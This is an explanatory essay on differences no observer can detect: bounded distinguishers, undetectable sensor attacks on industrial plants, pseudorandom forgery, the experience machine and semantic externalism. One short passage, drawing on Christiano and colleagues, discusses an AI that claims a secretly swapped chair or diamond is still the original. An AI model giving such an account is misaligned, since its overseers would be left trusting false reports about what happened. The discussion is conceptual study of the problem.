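Total variation covers every conceivable test of the observations, but people usually have only some of them. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study a measure that allows for this. They take a family F of tests, each of which returns 1 or 0, and define the "fooling distance" between P and Q as the largest gap that any test in the family can find:

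dist(P, Q) = max over tests f in F of |probability that f = 1 under P − probability that f = 1 under Q|.

If F is infinite, the maximum becomes a least upper bound. If F contains every possible test, the fooling distance equals TV. Adding a test to F can increase the distance but never reduce it. For the adulterated milk, the distance was close to zero when F contained only the nitrogen test, and adding one test for melamine would have brought it close to 1.

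Bun and colleagues restrict the family of tests because using every possible test takes far too much data. Checking whether n-bit strings are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples if the check must catch any difference in TV, or about 10^15 samples for strings of only 100 bits. It takes far fewer to catch only the differences that a limited family of tests could reveal.

### Readings that match an ordinary day

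A camera picture is one observation, but the sensors in a power station or a waterworks produce a continuous record, and engineers can check whether that record makes physical sense. If more water leaves a tank than enters it, the level has to fall. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out which attacks on such plants would survive this kind of check. Their definition of an undetectable attack is

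y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

Here y stands for the sensor readings, x₁ and x₂ for two possible starting conditions of the plant, and u for whatever the attacker does to the equipment or the readings. The 0 on the right means that there is no attack. An attack is undetectable if it leaves exactly the readings that the plant could have given on some day without an attack, even if they differ from the readings it would otherwise have given that day. One of the paper's simulated examples is the theft of water from a reservoir.

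Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three types of monitor. A static monitor checks only whether the readings at a given moment are consistent with one another. It misses every attack that changes the equipment without tampering with the readings, because accurate readings of a sabotaged plant still agree. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant behaves over time, which makes it much harder to evade. An active monitor also sends test signals into the plant.

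In the worst case, test signals do not make an attack any easier to detect, even though the attacker does not know them in advance. The paper's model is linear, so the effects of different inputs add together. A test signal therefore adds the same response to the readings from the attacked plant as to those from an ordinary day, and two records that matched without the signal still match with it.

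Recordings are an exception because they do not contain the response to a signal sent later. In principle, an active monitor can therefore catch a replay like the one at Natanz by sending such a signal, and Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replays are not the worst attacks a plant could face.

Their attacker has complete knowledge of the plant's design and its condition at every moment, and unlimited computing power. Real attackers know less. Whether an undetectable attack exists also depends on the plant's structure and on which equipment and readings the attacker can alter, so one can use the same mathematics to show that a plant is safe from a particular attacker. But because real sensors are noisy, small discrepancies between the attacker's readings and those of an ordinary day can pass as noise.

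### Differences that no feasible computation can find

Noise can also reveal a forgery. Real video contains random flicker from the camera's electronics. A forger who replays old footage repeats its flicker, which anyone can discover by comparing the two recordings. To avoid this, the forger needs fresh noise. Suppose the forger makes a million bits of it with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random number called the seed, here 128 bits long, into a much longer string that looks random.

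There are 2^128 possible seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2^128 different strings. Genuine noise, in which each bit is a fair coin toss, could be any of 2^1,000,000 strings. An investigator with unlimited computing power could therefore test a video by checking whether its noise is one of the strings the generator can produce. This test always flags forged noise, and it flags genuine noise with probability at most 2^128 / 2^1,000,000, or 2^(−999,872), which is effectively zero. The University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes on computational complexity, shows more generally that for a seed of k bits and an output of m bits, the test separates the two cases with an advantage of at least 1 − 2^(k−m). TV is therefore almost exactly 1, and the investigator could identify the forgery from one video.

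The obvious way to carry out the test is to try every seed, but this is impractical because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about 10 trillion years. Some generators have weaknesses that allow a faster test, but cryptographers believe that good generators have no such weaknesses.

*Selling train tickets by SMS* (2011) defines three standard terms for how alike two sources are. They are perfectly indistinguishable if no test shows any difference between them, and statistically indistinguishable if every test shows a difference below some small number. They are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in a feasible time shows only a negligible difference. Forged noise from a good generator is computationally indistinguishable from genuine noise, even though the two are statistically about as far apart as they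 can be.

This depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, explains that generators able to defeat every feasible test exist if and only if one-way functions do. According to the University of Ottawa notes, a proof that they exist would also settle P versus NP, the open problem of whether every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. Many functions do seem to be one-way, however, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.

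Goldreich illustrates the idea with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. Bob is right half the time if he guesses before the flip. He does no better if he guesses while the coin is in the air, even though its motion has already settled the result. Instruments that measure the motion precisely don't help if he can't process the measurements before he has to guess. He might start to win only if he connects them to a powerful computer. Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to the observer. The owner with a forged video is like Bob with instruments and no computer, because the recording contains everything needed for the right answer, but the owner can't work it out.

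A forger can fool an investigator who is just as clever. Christiano and colleagues note that if a person writes and encrypts a message, an identical person who sees only the encrypted version would take exponentially long to recover the message, even though the first person's only advantage is having chosen the secret.

The theory concerns noise whose statistical properties the forger knows exactly, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge a whole scene this well. A forged video also needs the right shadows, reflections and movements, and one consistent error would give investigators a feasible test. The theory also applies only to the recording, so the owner could still walk into the vault and find the pedestal empty.

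Goldreich also quotes Leibniz's principle that indistinguishable things are identical, and suggests treating computationally indistinguishable things as if they were identical. This makes sense for a program that needs random numbers, because if it behaved noticeably differently with pseudorandom ones, running it would be a feasible way to tell them apart. An owner who wants a diamond has no such reason to accept a perfect video of one.

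### Changes too small to notice

A fake can also replace the real thing gradually. Suppose the vault's alarm sounds whenever the diamond's weight changes by more than 0.01 carats from one day to the next. A thief who shaves off 0.005 carats a day will never set it off, and after 100 days will have half a carat. Anyone with a decent scale could then tell the diamond from the original, even though the alarm never detected a change from one day to the next.

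In philosophers' terms, indiscriminability is not transitive. If A weighs the same as B, and B weighs the same as C, then A must weigh the same as C. But a person may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still be able to tell A from C. Timothy Williamson's *Identity and Discrimination* (1990) explains this by treating discrimination as coming to know that two things are distinct. People can know that the ends of a series are distinct without knowing this about any two neighbours.

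Total variation (TV) can also build up over many small steps. The distance between the first and last states in a series can be as large as the sum of the distances between neighbours, so a thousand steps with a TV of 0.001 each can add up to 1. Cryptographers use a large total difference to show that at least one step must differ by a certain amount. In a typical proof from the Ottawa notes, a test separates two sources with an advantage of at least 1/6, and a series of m small changes turns one source into the other. At least one of those changes must then give an advantage of 1/(6m) or more. With a million changes, that guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00000017, which a single look would almost never reveal. If TV is exactly zero at every step, however, it is also zero between the first state and the last.

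The atom-by-atom robbery that Christiano and colleagues describe is closer to exact equality than to the shaving. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms, so a thief would have to replace some 16 trillion a second to replace them all in 20 years. The result would have the same size, shape and composition as the original. Comparing the last day's stone with complete records from the first day would reveal the shaving, but not this robbery.

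A thief who swapped the whole stone in a second for an equally good copy would leave the same object on the pedestal as the slow replacement would. Christiano and colleagues still regard the quick swap as a central example of undetectable robbery and the slow replacement as a borderline one, so the final state can't account for the difference.

### The history of a perfect copy

Even with unlimited computing power and every physically possible instrument, people could not distinguish a perfect copy from the original by examining the stone. In one sense the copy is not a fake, because a stone with a diamond's exact structure is a diamond, and jewellers sell laboratory-grown diamonds. An owner who wanted any diamond still has one, but an owner who wanted the particular diamond a grandmother wore does not. The adulterated milk involves no similar loss, because a substitute that matched milk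 protein in every physical respect would be milk protein and would feed a baby just as well.

Investigators could also look for evidence beyond the stone, such as the original in the robber's bag or footprints in the vault. Light that bounced off the robber and escaped through a window into space also carries an image of the theft, but nobody can catch up with it. If the other traces disappear too, the theft will still have happened, but no physically possible investigation may be able to establish that it did.

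The copy and the original therefore differ in their causal history, the events that produced each of them. Christiano and colleagues think this difference is the main thing an AI should be able to report. In one of their examples, someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one at 7:05. A chair normally looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing has happened to it, but this one looks the same because somebody chose it to match. An AI that said the original chair was still there would be unambiguously wrong, even if people could not understand how it was replaced.

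Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the person whose neurons are under outside control. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and a tiny machine in his brain works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". Bob gives the same reply he would have given anyway, but it would be false to say he gave it because he learned the answer in school. If Alice asks for a random number and the machine makes Bob say "7", they do not require the AI to report anything. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so the machine has not replaced any cause they had in mind.

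Asking about an object's history can also help when it is unclear what the object is. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is a strawberry. They can ask instead whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and which plant produced the seed. For an ordinary strawberry, the answers lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and that nobody disputes was a strawberry plant, while for the assembled one they lead back only to the AI.

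An unusual history does not always mean that something has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues also discuss the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one at a time. After many years the ship still looks the same because, as with the chair, people chose parts that matched. But the crew replaces the planks because they are rotting, to keep the ship afloat.

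## Whether people care about differences they will never notice

An owner who never learns that somebody swapped the diamond for a perfect copy will have the same experiences as an owner who still has the original. Philosophers who hold a mental-state theory would conclude that the swap cannot be bad for the owner, because they think how well a life goes for the person living it depends only on the experiences in it. Hedonism, the best-known theory of this kind, counts only pleasures and pains.

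*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) gives hedonism an exact form: if two beings felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives, they must also have been well and badly off in the same respects. The same idea works for any mental-state theory. Write E(A) for all the experiences in life A, and W(A) for how well that life goes for the person who lives it. The theory then implies that

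if E(A) = E(B), then W(A) = W(B).

On a mental-state theory, facts outside the mind can matter only through their effects on experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a Nobel Prize, which improves the winner's life through effects such as pleasure. On this theory, the prize would do nothing for a winner who died before hearing the news.

The view that well-being depends only on experience is false if two lives can contain the same experiences without being equally good for the people who live them. Philosophers have described several such pairs.

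### Undiscovered betrayals and unseen worlds

In his essay "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel considers the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If that were true, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune, as long as they were polite to his face and he never felt the effects. Nagel finds this hard to accept. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it would be strange to think betrayal is bad only because of that unhappiness.

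Shelly Kagan's "Me and My Life" (1994) describes a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him. In one version of the story he is right, but in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out.

The most famous case is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. He suggested that they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind.

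The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the version of the experience machine in Nozick's *The Examined Life* (1989), which removes some distractions. In this version, people enter for the rest of their lives and forget that they chose to. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone can have one, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

Roger Crisp defends hedonism, but in "Hedonism Reconsidered" (2006) he describes a purer test. One person freely chooses a rich and pleasant life, writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people. A second person has exactly the same experiences inside a machine.

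In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asks the reader to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever could see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, sunsets and stars, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He was replying to Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it.

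| Case | What stays the same | What differs | What readers judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's betrayal | Everything the victim experiences | What the friends do in secret | Whether the victim suffers a misfortune |
| Kagan's businessman | Everything the businessman experiences | Whether the love and respect are sincere | Which life is better |
| Nozick's machine | The belief that life is real | Contact with reality, and how pleasant the experiences are | Whether to enter |
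| Crisp's two lives | Every experience | Whether the achievements and relationships are real | Which life is better for the person |
| Moore's two worlds | The absence of any observer | How beautiful the world is | Which world it is better to have |

Nozick's machine differs from the other cases because it offers better experiences than real life. People who refuse it give up pleasure, which suggests that they care strongly about something else. But people who accept it may also care about reality and think that so much pleasure outweighs it.

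Moore's worlds test a different claim from the rest. Since nobody lives in either world, neither can be good or bad for anyone, and a hedonist about welfare could agree with Moore that the beautiful one is better. Later in the book, Moore says that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He also describes a solitary person who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for ever, though none of it exists. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real. This example came seven decades before Nozick's experience machine and, unlike Nozick's, keeps the person's experiences the same in both cases.

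### The case for experience alone

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick grants that someone may prefer to know the truth even when believing a fiction would be more pleasant, and that this person wants a relation between the mind and something outside it, not a kind of experience. Yet he thinks that when people reflect calmly, they can justify the importance they give to truth, beauty or freedom only by the happiness these things bring to sentient beings. He adds that common opinion praises such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce.

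If Sidgwick is right, we need to explain why so many people seem to value truth for its own sake. Part of his answer is that people who think constantly about their own pleasure tend to get less of it, and do better if they become absorbed in something else, such as a friendship or a scientific problem. A habit of valuing truth for itself could therefore make people happier. False beliefs usually cause trouble sooner or later, and a person who learns to dislike being deceived will avoid much of it. The habit then persists even when the person imagines a deception that never causes trouble.

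Crisp applies a similar explanation to achievement. He suggests that people's admiration for it may go back to distant ancestors who praised one another without much reflection, and that those who now value achievement for itself may be mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein goes further, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, so that even the desire to stay out of the machine exists because satisfying such desires has been pleasant.

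These explanations weaken the evidence against mental-state theories without removing it. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, notes that only Silverstein claims to show that anti-hedonist intuitions have no evidential force, and Lin rejects that claim. If people have their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, it does not follow that reproduction is what is really good. Likewise, if pleasure produced the desire for truth, it would not follow that pleasure is the only thing worth having. Evolution can also explain why people value pleasure, so a hedonist who uses this kind of argument must explain why it discredits only the other values.

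Defenders of hedonism also argue that people cannot properly imagine a deception that nobody will ever detect. A reader of the businessman example knows what his family says behind his back, and may feel the distress he would feel if he knew. Others worry about things the story rules out, such as Nozick's machine breaking down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey by Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, in which 34% of those who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with its description.

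Professional training does not seem to help people avoid such errors much. In Löhr's (2018) *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality either ignored part of the description or added to it. Some worried about leaving a spouse or a child, although the question was only about their own good.

People who misread the question might have given the same answer if they had read it correctly, so these figures show only that the answers are unreliable, not in which direction they are wrong. Answers to abstract questions are not obviously more reliable. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers recalls asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make their life worse if they never experience its effects. They answer confidently, but their answers often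 contradict what they say when he asks about being insulted behind their back.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different doubt, about Crisp's two lives. Because the real novelist and scientist adds something to the world and the person in the machine doesn't, a reader might admire the first life more on moral grounds and mistake that admiration for a judgement that the life is better for the person living it. The objection is weaker against Kagan's businessman, who can run the same company and give the same amount to charity whether or not his family loves him.

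### Choosing to enter or leave the machine

Nozick guessed that people would refuse to plug into an experience machine, and philosophers relied on his guess for decades. When researchers started asking people, most did refuse. Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

Some of them may have preferred the life they already had. In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed testing this by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and whether they would want to leave. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried a version of this test with American undergraduates. In his story, quoted in McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), a stranger comes to your door and says that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake. You can now stay or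 leave.

De Brigard varied what the students learned about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about it, compared with 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had experienced so far, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

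If people cared most about reality, roughly as many should leave the machine as refuse to enter it. De Brigard concludes that people dislike abandoning the life they know, whether real or virtual, and that their refusal of Nozick's offer is not evidence that they value contact with reality. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things to stay as they are "status quo bias".

That conclusion seems too strong. Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. An even split in a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 31% to 69% in the wider population. De Brigard also did not give Nozick's own question to any of his groups, so the comparison with 84% relies on Weijers's students in New Zealand.

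*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that De Brigard's design also reverses the bias rather than removing it. The machine is the status quo in his story, so any bias would favour staying, but 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave. This looks more like evidence that many people value reality than evidence that they don't, though a sample of 24 is too small to settle the question.

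Basil Smith proposed another explanation in 2011. Leaving the machine means losing the people and places you know, and wanting to keep them is not irrational. Smith tested a more varied group in two countries. When he stressed that people would have to start their lives over in reality, 71% preferred to stay in the machine. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, observes that the wish to keep relationships and places could explain De Brigard's results and his own just as well as status quo bias does.

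To reduce the bias, Weijers asked students to choose for a stranger named Boris. In the scenario, Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget making the choice. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends, and asked what would be best for Boris himself. Of about 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine, which is close to an even split. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

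The Boris scenario changes several features of Nozick's at once, so the fall from 84% to about 45% in favour of reality does not measure status quo bias alone. An earlier version of the study comes closer to isolating that bias. There, 75 of 124 participants recommended the machine to Boris when he had already spent half his life in it, compared with 45 of 93 when somebody offered him a place for the first time. The difference is about 12 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.051).

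Rowland thinks that many people who chose the machine for Boris may still value reality. Suppose that each person gives contact with reality a value c, measured in units of pleasure. A real life with pleasure R then beats a machine life with pleasure M if

R + c > M, or in other words if c > M − R.

For Weijers's Boris, M is much larger than R, so only people with a large c will choose reality. If M equals R, anyone with a positive c should choose it. Rowland tested the second case by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and had to begin one of two new lives, neither of which continued his old one. Rowland also stipulated that the machine was safe and would never fail. Of the 81 people he recruited online, 73 (just over 90%) chose reality.

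The two results are compatible even if nobody changed their mind about what matters. If both samples had similar values, roughly 45% of people would put some value on reality but not enough to give up as much pleasure as Weijers's machine offered. About the same number would refuse even that machine, and fewer than 10% would put no value on reality. These figures are surely only approximate, since the participants and the wording differed.

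Rowland's question is also flawed, because a convinced hedonist would think the two lives equally good and the form didn't offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. But Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality would have preferred to flip a coin. Most of the others gave reality itself as their reason.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a subtler difficulty. Suppose someone is 99% sure that hedonism is true. If both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure and brings a 1% chance of something else worth having, whose value is c. The expected advantage is 0.01 × c, which is small but more than zero, so even this person should choose the real life. A forced choice between equally happy lives therefore cannot show whether people care deeply about reality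 or only faintly suspect that it might matter. Nozick's scenario avoids this problem because people have to give up pleasure to stay outside.

People's choices also depend on how the pleasure is produced. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) offered some people a short version of Nozick's machine and others an "experience pill". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Part of the rise may be because a pill is less strange than a tank with electrodes. The pill also changes only how people feel, and leaves them able to perceive the world and deal with it. Someone who takes the pill but refuses the machine may be consistent, accepting any pleasure that does not require losing contact with reality.

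Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports two larger surveys about relationships. In the first, 42% of 140 Americans said they would accept a permanent place in a machine that offered much more enjoyable experiences, including time with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. In the second, Weijers told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted, and 68% accepted. He infers that reality loses about half its value for people who have lost their existing relationships.

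For some participants, "reality" may have meant mostly their actual family. If so, they cared about a hidden fact, because the machine in the first survey would have given them convincing copies. But in the second survey, staying outside also meant losing the experience of being with their family, which the machine would restore. A person who cared only about experience could change their answer for that reason, so the 26-point rise fits both explanations.

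More recent work has not resolved the matter. In 2021 Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. Her machine doesn't imitate a normal life, however, so people may have rejected the monotony rather than the lack of contact with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals to status quo bias, and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

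### Originals and perfect duplicates

Nobody in these surveys could actually enter a machine. One advantage of experiments with children is that the children believe the offer. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, studied children who were strongly attached to a soft toy or blanket. They showed the children a machine that could apparently copy any object. The machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, and the children were three to six years old, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*.

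The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object than for a favourite toy. In a second study, many older children valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy. They did not value the original more when it was another kind of valuable object. Hood and Bloom suggest that young children become attached to individual things independently of any properties they can perceive.

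A general suspicion of copies can't explain these contrasts, because it would have made the children refuse in every case. A child might still have suspected that the machine was imperfect and been unwilling to risk a beloved blanket, while caring less about an ordinary toy. That explanation fits the Queen's possession less well, since the children had no such attachment to it.

These children preferred an object because of its history, like an owner who wants the particular diamond a grandmother wore, but they knew which object was the original. The experiments do not show what would happen if a parent replaced a worn-out blanket with a perfect copy at night. The child would presumably sleep just as well. Nagel and Kagan ask whether the child would nonetheless have lost something. No test of the child's behaviour could answer that, because the child would behave the same way whether or not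 something had been lost.

Copying a living thing also raises the worry that the duplicate lacks something inside. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom let five- and six-year-olds watch a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. Someone who refuses a copy of a friend may likewise doubt that the copy remembers the friendship. They would then be objecting to a difference in the copy itself as well as in its history.

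### What people value and what is good for them

The surveys support the claim that many people prefer a real life to a deceptive one, even if they would never discover the deception. Fewer people express this preference if the machine is already familiar, if it offers much more pleasure, or if their families have gone. Neither result settles whether a hidden fact can make someone's life worse for them.

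People can value things that have no effect on their own welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and hoping that the stranger recovers. The stranger recovers years later, but Parfit never hears about it. What he wanted has happened, but it would be odd to say that this made his own life better. Someone could therefore accept hedonism about their own welfare and still prefer a real recovery to a faked one for the stranger's sake. That preference is about the state of the world, including parts that the person may infer but never observe.

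Some theories tie welfare more closely to what people value. On a standard desire-satisfaction theory, people's lives go better when the things they want actually happen. If most people want contact with reality, entering the experience machine would be bad for them. But the theory also implies that a person who truly wants to be in the machine is better off there, and many people who think life in the machine is bad would disagree. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions the common belief that the machine is a problem for hedonism but not for theories based on desire.

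The surveys can still count as evidence about welfare, but only with another step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which reality matters in itself to most people and the best explanation is that it really is good for them. Status quo bias and a wish to keep one's family are rival explanations. Even without these rivals, it would be invalid to infer what is valuable directly from what most people value. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that anyone who doesn't is mistaken.

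Lin avoids that step. He proposes that philosophers directly compare the welfare in two lives, instead of asking whether people would or should enter the machine. He argues that a life in contact with reality is better for the person than a life with exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the person, so he concludes that hedonism is false.

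The argument is valid, and hedonists accept the second premise, so the dispute is about the first. A hedonist may object that this premise assumes the conclusion. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument cannot all be true unless the conclusion is true, yet not every valid argument begs the question. He does not call his argument decisive, but thinks it gives people some reason to reject hedonism.

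Lin's question also makes the freebie problem less serious. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism has good reason to pick the real life if forced to choose, but if asked which life is better for the person, they should say that the two are probably equal. No survey described here has asked Lin's question in quite this form. Rowland came close when he asked what would be best for Boris to do "for himself", but his participants still had to recommend a choice. Even if most people agreed with Lin's first premise, a hedonist could still say that they had let moral admiration affect their answers or had failed to imagine a deception that stays hidden.

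Kagan agrees that the deceived businessman in his example has a worse life than a man whose family loves him. But he distinguishes the life, which includes relations to other people and distant events, from the person living it, who is just a body and a mind. He suggests that a person's welfare can change only if their body or mind changes. The family's deception changes neither, so the businessman himself may be no worse off, even though his life has gone badly.

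## What value words refer to

Kagan questions whether a hidden fact can change a person's welfare. Whether people get what they want is a separate question, and the answer depends on what exactly they wanted. Suppose the vault's owner says, "I want a diamond on that pedestal." A good enough imitation satisfies this wish if "diamond" means any stone that passes for a diamond in every test the owner could perform, but not if it means carbon with a particular crystal structure, even if the owner never finds out.

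Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If this is true of the words people use to state their wishes, those wishes can concern differences they could not detect. The case for externalism rests largely on work by Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge in the 1970s.

### Putnam's Twin Earth

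Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, attributes two assumptions to the traditional theory of meaning. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

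Putnam's counterexample is an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where some people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and seas tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. Putnam shortens its long chemical formula to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid is made of. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, feelings and interior monologue about what they both call "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. If a traveller had filled Oscar's glass with XYZ, Oscar would have mistakenly called it water.

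Someone might reply that in 1750 the word covered both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, answers by looking at how people teach the word. A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", on the assumption that the glass contains the same liquid that people nearby usually call water. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker takes the definition back. Otherwise the sample sets a standard, which one could read in two ways:

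1. In any possible world W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in W.
2. In any possible world W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

Putnam accepts the second reading, on which the actual sample sets the standard for "water" in every possible world, meaning every complete way that things could have been. On the first reading, "water" would be true of XYZ in a world where XYZ filled the sample glass. Discovering whether two liquids are the same can take any amount of research, so people can use the standard for centuries without knowing what a liquid must be to meet it.

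Critics point out that the human body is mostly water, so Oscar and his counterpart could not be exact physical duplicates. Putnam says that his stories do not depend on duplicates, and another of his examples avoids the problem. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

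Putnam's example of gold is closer to the vault. Most people care that a wedding ring really is gold and doesn't just look like it, yet few of them could test it. They can mean gold by "gold" because jewellers and chemists know how to recognise it. Putnam thinks even people who sell gold don't need this skill, as long as selling fakes is uncommon and anyone in doubt can easily consult an expert. If fakes were common, the word would still refer to gold, but many people would be wrong about whether they had any.

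### Kripke on names and natural kinds

Kripke came to similar conclusions by studying proper names. People associate names with descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander" for Aristotle, an example from University of Notre Dame lecture notes on Kripke's work. But Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had refused that job. Kripke calls a term rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. On his account, somebody first gives a person a name and others learn it from one another, forming a chain that leads back to the person. A speaker late in the chain can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing true about him.

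*Naming and Necessity* (Kripke, 1980) extends this account to natural kinds, such as gold and tigers. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold but is a different substance. Likewise, an animal could have all the features by which people first identified tigers without being a tiger. A University of Vermont handout calls such animals "fool's tigers". Real tigers might even turn out to have none of those features, if illusions or other errors had misled everyone. A description may help people find the right animals, but the nature those animals share determines which others count as tigers.

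Kripke also argues that a person could not have had a different origin. If he is right, a child who grew from a different egg and sperm would be a different child, however closely the two resembled each other.

### Burge on the role of the community

Putnam's water and Kripke's tigers have a hidden nature for scientists to discover. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Burge argues that social conventions can play the same role. His example is a patient whom later philosophers often call Alf (Segal, *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*). Alf correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. One day he wakes with a pain in his thigh and fears that the arthritis has spread there. It can't have, because by definition arthritis affects only the joints.

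Burge then imagines a second situation in which Alf's body and history are the same, but doctors and other speakers use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In this situation, Alf would be right to say that he had "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge concludes that Alf would have a different belief than in the first situation, even though nothing inside him is different, because nobody in the second community has singled out arthritis.

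An opponent could say that Alf has his own concept, which covers thighs as well as joints, and that his belief is true. But Burge's patient doesn't behave like someone with a private concept, because when the doctor corrects him, he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, still maintains that Burge's argument shows far less than its proponents, both internalists and externalists, have claimed.

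| Example | What fixes the reference | What the speaker need not know | Two speakers who are alike inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's "water" | Local samples and their hidden structure | The chemical formula | Refer to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth |
| Putnam's "elm" | Experts on whom the speaker relies | How to recognise an elm | Refer to different trees if their experts do |
| Kripke's names and kinds | An original bearer or sample, and a chain of speakers | Any description that picks it out | Refer to different things if their chains begin with different things |
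| Burge's "arthritis" | The community's standard usage | The full definition | Have different beliefs if their communities use the word differently |

### Diamonds, medicines and daughters

"Diamond" refers to things in much the same way as "gold". An owner who has never heard of carbon can still want a diamond, and a laboratory-grown diamond would satisfy that wish, but cut glass would not, however well it sparkled.

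"Medicine" covers thousands of substances that share no common structure. They are called medicines because of what they do for patients. A harmless new compound that prevented clots as well as heparin would give a patient who wanted medicine what they wanted, but not a patient who insisted on heparin. A sugar pill would give neither patient what they wanted, even if they felt better while a clot was forming. The effect that makes something a medicine happens in the body, where the patient may be unable to observe it.

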